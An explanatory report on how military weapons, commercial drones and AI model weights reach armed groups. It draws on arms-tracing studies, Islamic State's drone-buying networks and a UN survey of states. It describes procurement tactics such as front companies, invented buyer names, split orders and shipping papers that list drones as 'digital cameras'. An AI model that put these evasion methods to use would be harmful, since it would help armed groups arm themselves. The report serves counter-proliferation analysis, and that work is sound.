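# How drones, autonomous weapons and AI models reach armed groups, and which controls have worked

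## What is diversion, and how do investigators find where it happened?

Diversion is the passing of a weapon or other controlled item from its lawful holder or intended user to an unauthorised one. Insurgent, terrorist and criminal groups get much of their equipment this way. Inkstick reported in *Tracing Illicit Weapons in the Sahel* that most illicit factory-built weapons in West Africa and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, were made and exported legally before being diverted. Investigators have spent more than a decade working out how rifles, rockets and ammunition leave their lawful holders. The same question now applies to commercial drones, machines that can navigate or follow a target by themselves, and AI model files, but much less has been documented about them.

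A trace can show how quickly a lawfully exported weapon reached an armed group. *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) is a study of the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, published by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), whose teams inspect weapons in war zones. It describes an anti-tank missile that the US Army bought from Bulgaria through an American company. The missile was exported on 12 December 2015, with papers naming the United States as the end user. Iraqi police took its tube from Islamic State fighters during the battle for Ramadi, which ended on 9 February 2016, and a CAR team photographed it nine days later. The missile had therefore gone from a lawful export to Islamic State in 59 days at most.

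Both ends of that chain are documented, but the middle is inferred, including the handover to Islamic State, which can only be placed between export and recovery. In December 2016 a Syrian rebel faction published photographs of its fighters with the same type of missile. It had the same lot number as the Ramadi missile and a close serial number (365 against 286). CAR concluded that both missiles came through one supply chain and that the United States had passed such weapons to Syrian opposition forces. CAR also cited the short time between export and recovery, and the absence of similar weapons from Iraqi stocks. Washington had not answered CAR's request for information when the study came out.

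### The terms

The point of diversion is the step in an item's chain of owners at which it left lawful hands. For the missile, CAR's evidence puts that step after the sale to the US Army and before the arrival in Iraq. A retransfer happens when a buyer passes imported items on to someone else. Many exporters forbid this without their consent, usually through an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use an item and usually promises not to pass it on without permission. A government can also carry out an end-use check, an inspection or inquiry before or after delivery to confirm that the stated user has the item. CAR found that most of the American retransfers it traced broke clauses in certificates that the United States had given to European suppliers. It stressed that neither the manufacturers nor their governments had acted unlawfully.

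No international agreement defines diversion, not even the Arms Trade Treaty, which has been in force since December 2014 and has an article on preventing it. *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a framework by Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and others for the UN's disarmament research institute, therefore uses a description that colleagues had drawn from existing law and practice. It describes diversion as the rerouting or appropriation of arms, contrary to national or international law, in a way that may change who controls or owns them. CAR uses a simpler definition, which covers any loss of weapons or ammunition from state control that puts them in the hands of unauthorised users. The two definitions can give different answers. If a government buys rifles, promises the maker nothing about their use, and gives them to rebels in a neighbouring country, CAR would count that as diversion. Under the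 description drawn from law, it would depend on whether some rule, such as an arms embargo, prohibited the gift.

An armed group is an insurgent, terrorist or criminal organisation outside state control that uses or can use armed force. Researchers often separate groups that fight for political ends from groups that commit crimes for money, but Pinson's *Addressing the linkages between illicit arms, organized crime and armed conflict* describes how the two overlap in practice. Criminal groups sell arms to insurgents and can become parties to the war, while insurgents turn to extortion and smuggling to pay for the fighting.

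An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some task, such as navigating or following a target, without continuous human control. A drone with autonomous navigation holds its course or reaches a set place without a pilot steering it. In target following, a person picks out an object and the machine keeps it in view or steers towards it. In target selection, the software picks the object to attack, and no person chooses that particular target. These abilities differ greatly in seriousness, and a drone may have one without the others, so the word "autonomous" alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a machine is. The software is often an onboard model, a small AI model that runs on the machine itself, so autonomy can reach a new owner inside a piece of hardware or separately, as a file.

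Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and gives other people hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet. The idea of diversion fits closed models well enough, because the developer is the lawful holder and a theft or leak would be the point of diversion. It fits open-weight models badly, because their developers let anyone download the file. A member of an armed group who does so has taken something offered to everybody, even if the licence rules out some uses. Theft of a closed model's weights may also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while a stolen rifle is missing from the armoury.

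### How a trace works

Field tracing means recording a recovered item's marks at the place it was found, then asking makers, sellers and governments who held it. CAR does this in wars, often close to the front, much as police have long traced guns from crime scenes.

Investigators need physical access to the weapons. According to *Field Work* by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), its teams inspect weapons that state forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that insurgents still hold. They photograph every item and record the date and location. For the Islamic State study, CAR's teams spent 111 days inspecting weapons and ammunition in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, and documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition. They use photographs from social media only occasionally, because their origin is hard to verify and the identifying marks are sometimes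 inside the weapon.

A serial number identifies a single weapon, while a lot number identifies a production batch and is the usual way to trace ammunition. Some importing states add their own mark to weapons they receive, which saves investigators a great deal of work because they can place the weapon in that government's custody before writing to the factory. Investigators also use documents and interviews. Conflict Armament Research says its materials include packing lists, bills of lading, cargo manifests and interviews with the people who used the weapons.

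Investigators can get results by comparing marks before any government has replied. Almost half of the Islamic State weapons that CAR documented (845) had serial numbers close to those of identical weapons in the same sample. They formed 240 sets, each from one production run and probably from the same or successive shipments. In one store south of Mosul, CAR found 122 light machine guns of a single model with closely spaced serial numbers, and inferred one large diversion from one intended user. In 2016 Islamic State published a video of arms that it had captured from a Syrian faction trained by the United States. The lot number on a crate of rockets in the video matched rockets that Romania had delivered to the US Army in December 2014, and also rockets that Iraqi forces had taken from an Islamic State convoy near Fallujah. The match ties both finds to one consignment, but it does not prove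 that the convoy's rockets came from the faction, because the consignment contained more than 9,000 rockets. The video does document a capture from the faction, and there is no such record of a handover in the missile case.

After the field visit, analysts at Conflict Armament Research (CAR) check each case for inconsistencies. If the case needs a formal trace, CAR writes to the manufacturer or to a government in the chain of custody to ask who received the item and when. It sends requests for governments to their missions at the United Nations in New York. If the reply identifies the next holder, CAR can write to that holder with the same question. Governments have 28 days to object before CAR publishes the case on iTrace, its public database. Anyone involved can contest the entry afterwards, and CAR may take it down while it settles the dispute.

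Most traces stop short of the point of diversion, often because trace requests go unanswered. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 requests between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent, according to its paper *A Case For Tracing*. The rate varies widely by country, and seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Most replies gave CAR a basis for further inquiry, and about a quarter of those led to a request to someone further along the chain. Others contained nothing CAR could use.

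Age is another obstacle. In 30 per cent of the traces that CAR attempted, it could not get the records because the state or company that held them had destroyed or discarded them, described them as expired, or ceased to exist. Under the International Tracing Instrument, a UN agreement on marking and tracing small arms, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20. The Arms Trade Treaty's minimum is ten. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons that CAR could date, 71 per cent were more than 20 years old and 64 per cent were more than 30, so a government can meet all its record-keeping commitments and still have no records to send.

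Some items carry nothing that investigators can trace. Small-calibre rounds made up almost 93 per cent of the ammunition in the Islamic State sample, and manufacturers usually put the lot number on the box, so investigators can seldom trace a loose cartridge. Suppliers who want to hide their role sometimes remove factory marks. CAR also requests traces for only some of what it documents, generally the items that matter most to an investigation, because a request for every rifle would overwhelm the governments and companies that have to search their files.

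### How military weapons leave lawful hands

CAR published its results by type of diversion in *Typology of Diversion* (2018). By then its teams had recorded more than 500,000 weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items in 23 conflict-affected countries and grouped them into 11,093 cases. A case consists of one or more items from the same manufacturer and production date that an unauthorised user held at some stage, so it can be a single rifle or a truckload of cartridges. CAR had identified the point of diversion in 1,072 of the 11,093 cases, a little under 10 per cent. Those 1,072 cases involved 735 weapons and 206,198 units of ammunition.

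| Type of diversion | Cases | Share of cases | Weapons | Units of ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield capture | 321 | 30% | 183 | 3,600 |
| Loss from national custody, means unknown | 291 | 27% | 233 | 747 |
| State-sponsored diversion | 236 | 22% | 115 | 119,406 |
| Poor stockpile security | 124 | 12% | 125 | 0 |
| State collapse | 57 | 5% | 43 | 2,186 |
| Unclear | 43 | 4% | 36 | 80,259 |

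The item counts in the bottom row come from subtracting the other rows from CAR's totals.

Battlefield capture means fighters seized the items from state forces in combat. It was significant in every region where CAR worked. It can happen soon after a sale, since in 16 per cent of the capture cases the items dated from 2010 or later. State collapse covers weapons that dispersed when a government lost control of its forces, as in Libya.

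Poor stockpile security covers losses from government or civilian stores through carelessness or theft. The 124 cases involved 125 weapons, which CAR read as a sign of small local thefts followed by resale. The category includes no ammunition cases because states rarely keep detailed inventories of their cartridges, so investigators can hardly ever prove that some went missing from a particular store.

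In the 291 cases of loss from national custody, CAR knew which government last had the items but not how they were lost. In 178 of them the evidence was an import or arsenal mark. In the other 113, an exporter confirmed that the country where CAR found the items had signed for them as end user. CAR thought the items in these 113 cases had most probably been captured by fighters or leaked from badly guarded stores. If so, the true shares of capture and theft are higher than the table suggests. Capture, poor storage and unexplained loss together account for 736 cases, or 69 per cent of those with a known point of diversion, so in most of those cases the last lawful holder on record was a government that had the weapons for its own forces.

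State-sponsored diversion, in which a government puts weapons into unauthorised hands on purpose, followed three patterns:

- Direct supply from the country of manufacture accounted for 44 cases. A single manufacturing country was behind all of them, and the deliveries went to two African countries.
- Retransfer of imported items, with no known end-user certificate, accounted for 150 cases. Two countries had passed the items on, and CAR found them in four African countries.
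- Retransfer in apparent breach of an end-user certificate accounted for 42 cases. Six countries had originally exported the items, and their replies to CAR pointed to 11 states that seem to have passed them on despite signing.

The middle figure is partly due to manufacturers not having replied. In nearly all of the 150 cases, CAR was still waiting for a manufacturer to answer its letter, so it could not tell whether the buyer had promised anything. With full replies, some of those cases would probably turn out to involve broken promises.

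The ranking also depends on whether cases or units of ammunition are counted. State sponsorship ranks third by number of cases but accounts for 58 per cent of the ammunition, while battlefield capture accounts for less than 2 per cent. A government can send a rebel movement tens of thousands of cartridges, whereas a raid yields only what the outpost had in store. The case count therefore probably understates how much a state sponsor matters to an armed group that needs to keep shooting.

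CAR's *Salafi Jihadists in the Central Sahel* (2025) gives a fuller picture of groups without such a sponsor. It examined more than 700 weapons recovered between 2015 and 2023 from jihadist groups in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. At least one-fifth came from the custody of eight North and West African states. CAR found no supply source unique to the jihadists, who relied on the same local and predatory methods as other armed groups in the region. *Raids on military stocks fuel conflict in Sahel* (2025), a report by the news agency BSS, quotes the researchers as seeing no evidence of direct supply from outside the central Sahel.

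The one-fifth figure is a minimum because it includes a weapon only if evidence, such as a national mark or an exporter's reply, shows that a state once held it. Diverted weapons without such evidence are left out. ReliefWeb's *Point-Blank*, a commentary on the study, calls the figure almost certainly an underestimate. Separate work by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2023) is consistent with this, finding that diversion from national armed forces, through capture, theft or corrupt sales, is a primary source of firearms in the Sahel today.

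Recent cartridges are better evidence of recent diversion than rifles are, because fighters use up cartridges and must replace them. A rifle lasts for decades and may have changed hands many times, which makes its point of diversion hard to find. ADF's *Report Weapons Looted From Militaries Fuel Sahel Jihadist Violence* (2025), an account in a magazine on African military affairs, notes that the groups typically carry assault rifles from the 1960s and 1970s. Weapons made and exported to the region after Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 were only 7 per cent of those seized. More than half of the small-calibre ammunition was less than ten years old when security forces recovered it, and much of it had gone first to the region's own armies. Similarly, less than 2 per cent of Islamic State's weapons in Iraq and Syria dated from 2010 or later, compared with more than 15 per cent of its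 ammunition.

Individual seizures do not always follow the regional pattern. Inkstick describes weapons seized in central Niger in February 2022 that European and Asian factories had made only a few years earlier and that had allegedly passed through Libya, a country under a UN arms embargo. CAR's finding that the jihadist groups do not rely systematically on such long-range sources does not rule out single shipments.

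### What the sample cannot support

CAR's teams can work only where security conditions and national authorities allow, and CAR states in the *Typology of Diversion* that its data are not a representative model of diversion risk in any region or country. Of the 1,072 cases, 575 came from East Africa and 375 from the Middle East, together 89 per cent of the total. West Africa supplied 73, Central Africa 36 and South-East Asia 13, but the low count for South-East Asia does not show that diversion is rare there. The country where CAR recorded an item is also often different from the country where it was diverted. In the Islamic State study, CAR had to stop its visits to Syria in September 2015 because of border restrictions, and it warned that this made some comparisons between Iraq and Syria unsound.

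Some weapons disappear before investigators arrive. Islamic State's propaganda often showed American rifles captured from the Iraqi army, yet only 2 per cent of the weapons CAR documented were made in the United States. The group may have captured fewer rifles than its videos implied, or, as CAR suggested, soldiers who recovered these prized rifles may have handed them out again at once. CAR's sample is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

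CAR classified only 1,072 of the 11,093 cases, which also distorts the percentages. It can classify a case when the item has legible marks, records survive and somebody answers its enquiries. A rifle with a national import mark is easy to classify, but one that moved quietly through two governments that do not reply may never be classified. The percentages therefore partly reflect who marks weapons, keeps files and answers letters. Battlefield capture would account for 3 per cent of all cases if it explained none of the 10,021 unclassified ones, and 93 per cent if it explained all of them. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the data are not enough to determine where. The counts also pool finds from several years and changing sets of countries, so they cannot be used to identify a trend.

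Tracing is much stronger on particular chains. One well-documented case proves that a route exists and can show the longest the journey could have taken, which was 59 days for the missile. Repeated finds from a single consignment can link a supplier to a group, and a count of marked weapons can give a minimum for the number diverted, as it did in the Sahel.

These figures describe military materiel, mostly small arms, and goods from civilian markets may follow a different pattern. CAR's Islamic State study found that the group's factory-made weapons came largely from government stocks and supplies, while the ingredients and parts for its home-made bombs were mostly ordinary commercial products bought in bulk, sometimes from the same supplier over long periods. The group also bought its drones commercially, and CAR traced them to several countries in Europe and the Middle East. Commercial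 markets also supply FPV drones, small "first-person view" aircraft whose pilots see through the onboard camera and often use them as one-way weapons. Many multipurpose components, civilian parts such as motors or autopilots that can also go into a weapon, come from the same markets.

Investigators have different evidence for such goods. A hobby drone has no arsenal mark, and its buyer normally hasn't signed an end-user certificate. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) notes that some of these products fall outside export controls altogether. The useful records are those of the manufacturer, the distributor and the shop, and the point of diversion may be an ordinary sale to a customer who raised no suspicion. Since no state ever had custody of the drone, the sale would not count as diversion under the definition CAR used in 2018. According to CAR's list of publications, the 2026 issue of its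 digest on diversion covers the commercial drones that armed groups buy and modify.

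## How did Islamic State buy its drones?

Islamic State's purchases of commercial drones are unusually well documented. Police and courts in several countries identified some of the people who placed the orders, and Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) traced drones recovered by Iraqi forces back to the sellers.

The group flew drones for reconnaissance and filming before it used them as weapons. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the group was publishing video of quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, dropping munitions on troops and vehicles. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, puts the peak of the bombing in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. The group was then carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone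 bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. An American general recalled one 24-hour period with 70 drones in the air, 12 of them overhead at once.

US military officials believed that the bombs killed more than a dozen people. The bombs injured many more. A Mosul surgeon said his hospital received ten or more drone casualties a day in February 2017. The monthly bombing totals may be too low. A soldier near Raqqa, the group's headquarters in Syria, told French journalists in June 2017 that drones bombed his position 15 or 16 times a day, which would be more than 100 times a week. He may have been describing an unusually bad period, but Rassler treats his account as a sign that the campaign continued at the same pace into the summer.

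### The IBACS network

Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had lived in Wales, ran IT and electronics companies with his older brother. Five of the British ones had variants of the name IBACS, and related businesses operated in Bangladesh and later in Spain. One British company advertised till systems for restaurants and shops. According to the FBI, Sujan travelled to Raqqa in mid-2014 and worked for Islamic State as an IT and weapons specialist, while orders continued in the names of his companies.

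Rassler reconstructed the purchases mainly from exhibits in an American trial. The defendant, a Maryland man, had received money from the network for an attack in the United States but had not bought any drones himself. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan and his associates bought drone and model-aircraft parts, rocket components, and devices for detecting surveillance from at least nine companies, often under invented Western names. Investigators believed that Islamic State wanted the goods for a project to counter the much larger drones that the United States and others were flying over its territory.

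Several shipments went to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from Tal Abyad, a Syrian border town that Islamic State then held. On 24 March 2015 one seller received twelve orders for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000 in total, all for delivery to Şanlıurfa. Rassler found no sign that the purchases themselves were illegal, but he thought the destination and the repeated orders should have prompted questions.

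Two checks stopped deliveries. A company that had sent three detection devices to Şanlıurfa in February 2015 cancelled an order for ten more the following month, because the buyer wanted them sent somewhere other than the address on the payment account. That summer, Turkish authorities held a parcel of flight computers for model rockets and returned it to the American seller. Neither check exposed the network, and Sujan kept ordering after the cancellation.

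A coalition air strike killed Sujan near Raqqa on 10 December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. His brother had already moved to Spain, where he set up another technology company. Spanish police said he used the same suppliers, contacts and customers as before. As far as Rassler could tell, these later purchases focused more on complete drones and the parts to turn them into weapons. The purchases continued until September 2017, when police arrested the brother in Spain and 11 people in Bangladesh.

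### A second network in Denmark

Islamic State had at least one other source of drone parts in Europe. *The Controller*, a 2020 Combating Terrorism Center article by Danish journalists, describes it using trial records and interviews. The organiser was Basil Hassan, a Danish engineering graduate whom police suspected of trying to murder a critic of Islam. He ordered model-aircraft parts online and had them delivered to friends in Denmark, who posted them to Turkey or Lebanon. Police later found accounts kept for the Islamic State brigade that developed drones, including a spreadsheet listing more than $120,000 of purchases between autumn 2013 and spring 2014.

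Danish police noticed these orders in autumn 2013 because they were already watching Hassan, but did not yet know what the parts were for. They searched his friends' homes in April 2014 and found the spreadsheet, and Turkish police arrested Hassan the same month. Turkey released him that autumn, apparently in a prisoner exchange with Islamic State. The two friends seem to have stopped buying after the searches. Hassan found another supplier, a Copenhagen driver who bought about $30,000 of drone computers and other parts between 2016 and September 2017. Two salesmen at the drone shop were helping the police, who had bugged the driver's car and home.

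In November 2019, a Copenhagen court found three men guilty of helping a terrorist organisation but cleared them of more serious terrorism charges (Associated Press, 2019). One of them was convicted on appeal of attempted complicity in terrorism, and Denmark's supreme court upheld that conviction and raised his sentence to ten years (Højesteret, 2021). He had bought six thermal cameras in July 2017, intending them for Islamic State drones, and the judges held that he could be guilty without knowing how the group would carry out each attack. The other two men kept sentences of four and a half years and three years.

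The journalists also found the man whom Danish investigators consider the middleman in Turkey. He questioned why anyone would bring drones in by courier from Denmark when they were on sale in Turkey. He had a motive to play down the Danish link, but he was right that Turkey had drones for sale, and CAR traced one of the recovered quadcopters to a Turkish distributor.

### Tracing the recovered drones

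Conflict Armament Research documented 28 quadcopters, all from one Chinese-made series, that Iraqi forces had recovered between December 2016 and September 2019. It traced seven of them to independent distributors: two in Kuwait, two in Singapore, and one each in Lebanon, Turkey and Uzbekistan. It could not trace five of the seven beyond the distributor. For the other two, it identified the next company in the chain but could not establish how either drone reached Islamic State.

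One of those two trails led to an IT company in Baghdad that denied buying any drones. The Lebanese distributor's records showed that it had sold the company the drone in November 2015, and the distributor said the company had bought 21 in total, in five consignments. Conflict Armament Research had an invoice for the sale but could not tell who had taken the drones away.

The other trail led to a company in Dubai, which bought 150 quadcopters from the Singapore distributor in August 2016. One of them turned up in Iraq. The company's owner told Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that it had sold all its quadcopters one at a time to walk-in customers who paid cash. It kept no record of the customers or the serial numbers they bought, and the owner said no rule in Dubai required one at the time. The distributor said it sold this company about 100 quadcopters a month during a busy period in late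 2015 and 2016, but CAR could confirm only the August shipment. That shipment alone was more than five times the size of CAR's entire sample from Iraq. The United Arab Emirates began requiring owners to register their drones in May 2017.

The quadcopters on these invoices cost $1,000 to $1,500 each. CAR thought the high price helped explain why the group's buyers spread out their purchases, since a bulk order would have needed a large bank transfer that investigators could trace. Drones were also on sale in so many places that the group had little need for a central supplier.

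Unlike rifles, some drones must be activated online before they are used, which creates a record. CAR's head of operations in Iraq and Syria told Rassler that buyers often bought a drone in one country and activated it in another before Islamic State used it in a third. One drone came from an Indian website in August 2016, was active in the United Kingdom by November, and reached Tal Afar in northern Iraq soon afterwards. The location in an activation record may be false, so investigators can treat it only as a lead.

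### Why the two investigations found different sellers

When Rassler compared the evidence in 2018, CAR had traced nine drones to seven sellers, none of which was among the nine companies that had supplied Sujan and his associates. Rassler's often-quoted total of at least 16 companies in at least seven countries matches the sum of the two lists, so it covers all of Islamic State's known drone suppliers, not just those of the IBACS network. CAR's 2020 study found other sellers in Germany, the United Kingdom and Singapore.

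Rassler offered three explanations for the lack of overlap. The published IBACS orders stop in August 2015, so Sujan's brother or the Danish buyers could have bought some of the traced drones later. The group may also have changed sellers over time, perhaps to avoid attracting attention. Or it may have had several buying networks at once, working together or separately.

A simpler explanation, which he did not list, is that the two sets of goods were different. The trial evidence covered parts and specialised equipment, while CAR was tracing finished quadcopters. A company that makes camera mounts for industry would not normally sell hobby drones, so the two lists could differ completely even if one network had placed every order. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence of undetected networks.

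The number of drones is stronger evidence that Islamic State had other supply channels. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that a Kurdish intelligence official told the Danish journalists his forces had collected more than 200 drones in Raqqa alone, some of them home-made. CAR has traced seven quadcopters from Iraq to a distributor, but none all the way to the group. Rassler also thought the number of drone missions in 2017 suggested further channels. The Danish case supports him, because the journalists described Hassan's network as one of several and could not conclusively connect it to Sujan's.

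An undetected channel could have been simpler than IBACS, which used companies, invented staff and foreign bank accounts. One person could have supplied a drone by buying a quadcopter in a shop and taking it to Turkey. Dozens of such buyers could have supplied a large part of the fleet without leaving any evidence for a court to examine.

### Traders near the border

By contrast, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found that several kinds of bulk goods, which at first seemed unconnected, had passed through the same few families of traders in southern Turkey, close to crossings into Islamic State territory. The families gathered goods from different sellers for the next stage of the journey. CAR called them choke points, where police might have interrupted several supply lines at once. It found no evidence that the families knew they were supplying Islamic State.

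A small mobile phone shop in Şanlıurfa was one such point. It was the delivery address for a small jet engine and surveillance detectors that Sujan's network had bought. In late 2014 or early 2015 the shop ordered six tonnes of aluminium paste, an industrial pigment that Islamic State used in explosives, from a distributor in Istanbul. The order, the shop's only one with that distributor, cost about $18,000. CAR later documented more than 100 drums of paste from the same distributor at six Islamic State explosives sites in Iraq. The distributor had not recorded which customer received which batch, so CAR could not prove that those drums came from the shop's order.

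A second family in the region had links to fertiliser and sorbitol, a food additive that the group used in rocket fuel. A fertiliser dealer and another man paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes of sorbitol on behalf of two Syrian companies. The dealer told Conflict Armament Research that he knew nothing about the payments. The other man said he had bought sorbitol for the companies without knowing what it was for.

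CAR drew a list of "red flags" from these cases. Most were mismatches between the buyer, the payer, the delivery address and the goods. Others included a new customer placing a very large order, and a customer who would communicate only in writing. The table gives some of the clearest examples and who could have noticed them. The repeated orders are from Rassler and the other examples are from CAR.

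| Warning sign | Example | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods unrelated to the buyer's business | A phone shop ordered six tonnes of industrial pigment | The Istanbul distributor | Late 2014 or early 2015 |
| Delivery to an unrelated address | A British seller of till systems asked for a jet engine to go to the phone shop | The German supplier | December 2014 |
| Repeated identical orders | One seller received twelve in a day | The seller | March 2015 |
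| Payment by an unrelated third party | An Istanbul car-hire firm paid for a British company's motion-control units | The North American supplier | Mid-2015 |
| Sudden growth in a trade | Turkey's registered sorbitol exports to Syria grew about elevenfold in a year | Customs and trade officials | 2015 |
| Papers that do not mention a drone | A shipment of quadcopters travelled as "digital cameras" | The manufacturer, and anyone who compared the papers with the goods | August 2016 |

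Each of these people saw only part of the pattern. The German supplier knew that a till company wanted a jet engine sent to Turkey, but not that the same address had ordered tonnes of pigment. The Istanbul distributor knew about the pigment but not the engine. Conflict Armament Research concluded that usually only regional distributors, not manufacturers, could see the connected buyers. It also stressed that no single sign would have proved anything. Someone outside a sale may pay the bill as a favour to a relative, and many honest customers prefer email.

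Some of the signs became clear only in hindsight. The Istanbul distributor identified the phone shop's order as unusual when it reviewed its customer list for CAR, in an inquiry that began more than three years after the sale. The motion-control units were for an automated anti-aircraft system that the group apparently never completed. Some suppliers to that project did become suspicious and ended their contracts early. In the same period, Sujan's associates registered a second British company with invented directors. The company register did not check identities, so a supplier who looked the company up would have found a genuine registration.

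Turkish police knew more than any of the sellers did. In July 2015, after four months of surveillance, they arrested the phone shop's owner, two of his brothers and four other men. The rocket parts that Turkey returned were ordered around the end of that month, and the parcel was addressed to one of the arrested brothers. He told Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that he was already in custody and that the shop had never sold anything to Islamic State. CAR does not establish whether the arrests led to the seizure.

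Russia later named the shop in a 2016 letter to the UN Security Council. CAR's study was the first to publicly corroborate this, but it found nothing to support Russia's claim that Turkish authorities were complicit. In November 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men with the same names as the shop's owner and his brother. CAR concluded from identity and census records that they were probably a cousin and an uncle who had no part in the shop. The shop's company no longer existed by the time of the sanctions.

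The quadcopters themselves gave sellers much less to notice. Someone who buys one drone for cash in an electronics shop looks like any other customer, and most of the warning signs identified by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) would not apply. Customs data were little help either. Shipping papers listed "digital cameras", and an invoice for the Dubai shipment used a customs code for toys. Emirati imports from Hong Kong under that code jumped in 2016, but the code covers many other products, so CAR could not attribute the whole increase to drones.

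### Why the drone attacks fell

By September 2017 Islamic State's drone campaign had nearly collapsed. US-backed fighters reported seeing the group's small drones seven times that month, according to American military figures cited in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017), published on 28 September. The spring figure counts bombings rather than sightings, so the two are not strictly comparable. But a force under regular attack would normally see at least as many drones as bombings, and the drop is far too large to be explained by the difference in counting.

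The timing gives little reason to think that arrests or trade controls caused the fall in attacks. Sujan's death and the first arrests came ten months before the group's first deadly drone attack. The arrests in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark came on 22 and 23 September 2017, when the attacks had already dwindled. Islamic State had lost its border route through Tal Abyad by late 2015, well before the peak, so that loss did not prevent the campaign. The Emirati registration rule came in May 2017 and could not affect drones the group already had.

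Buyers were also still active in the summer of 2017. The Danish defendant bought his thermal cameras on 4 July, a few weeks after the soldier near Raqqa described daily bombing. The available accounts suggest that the group used drones heavily until shortly before it lost its cities and workshops. If a shortage of drones had ended the campaign, attacks should have become rarer while the group still held them.

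Military pressure fits the timing of the decline much better. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017, and Raqqa was under siege by then. According to Rassler, American aircraft destroyed several drone depots, machine workshops and pilot schools that summer and killed eight commanders responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. The group also lost many of the front lines where it had used drones. Electronic defences were spreading at the same time, and the main manufacturer had programmed no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, so the loss of territory may not explain the whole decline.

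Air strikes, rather than export rules or shop records, put some of this pressure on supply by killing commanders who obtained the drones. Trade controls might have done more earlier. Conflict Armament Research thought that identifying the border traders sooner could have interrupted the large flows of goods in 2015. That argument is strongest for chemicals and specialised parts, which passed through a few hands, and much weaker for quadcopters from ordinary shops.

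CAR also warned that surviving cells could use similar supply chains, because these had not depended on holding territory. The United States had launched a $700 million programme to develop defences against small drones, but Rassler could find no figure for what it was spending to identify the people who supplied the drones.

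## How do armed groups buy and build drones today?

The widest evidence on how armed groups obtain drones comes from governments. In August 2022 the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent a questionnaire to every UN member state. UNOCT's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) presents the results. Officials from 21 states, mostly from defence, interior or intelligence bodies, replied by the February 2023 deadline. The researchers also held three days of online meetings for governments, with more than 400 participants from over 30 states.

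In the questionnaire, the researchers asked states which of six routes, or "other", armed groups had used or tried to use. They adapted the list from one that Malaret Baldo and others drew up for conventional weapons. The table shows how many states reported each route.

| Route | All (21) | Africa (6) | Americas (5) | Asia-Pacific (7) | Europe (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
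| Trafficking across borders | 11 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Illicit manufacture or modification | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| State sponsorship | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss by soldiers or police in active use | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody checked these answers, and states chose whether to take part. The counts also combine failed and successful attempts to get drones, so a government that had caught one would-be buyer counts the same as one whose army comes under drone attack every week. In six states more than one official replied, and the researchers counted a route if any of them named it. Eight governments reported state sponsorship, but only one gave information to support the claim.

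UNOCT's mean of 2.6 routes per state includes four states that reported none, three of which said they had no experience of armed groups using or trying to use drones. The other 17 named more than three routes each on average, and two states with long-running terrorist violence named all seven.

The routes overlap. Trafficking describes how a drone was moved rather than where it came from, so a quadcopter bought in a shop and smuggled over a border could count under both headings. Nine of the ten states that reported illicit manufacture also reported another route, most often the purchase of components. More of these answers probably involve the commercial market than the figure of 14 suggests.

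### Why the order differs from that of military weapons

Battlefield capture was the most common source of weapons in CAR's traced cases, ahead of unexplained loss from national custody, state sponsorship and poor stockpile security. In the drone survey, the most common source was purchase, with capture and theft last.

Differences in ownership explain most of the reversal. Armies and police forces hold most rockets and military rifles, so a group that wants them usually has to capture them, steal them or get them from a friendly government. Small drones were on open sale at the time of the survey, so a group that could buy one in a nearby city had little reason to raid an outpost for it.

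Differences in method also explain some of the gap between the two rankings. CAR's typology had no category for shop sales. It also counted finds, mostly from war zones, while the survey counted governments, some of which had no war on their territory. The rankings are therefore not strictly comparable. The low rank of capture and theft is more reliable, because both were on the list shown to officials and few chose either.

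The order could change as armies fly and lose more small drones. UNOCT thought that theft and capture might become more common for this reason, and noted that the states reporting such losses were typically already fighting a war or insurgency. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) describes how rebels who seized parts of Kidal, a city in northern Mali, in April 2026 briefly held an intact control station for the army's large Turkish-made drones. Such a station is of little use without the aircraft and a trained crew.

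### How many groups have drones?

Published totals of armed groups with drones range from 3 to 65, depending on what the researchers counted. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* lists three groups with military-grade drones: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all backed by Iran. With commercial drones included, it lists 40 groups, on every continent except Antarctica.

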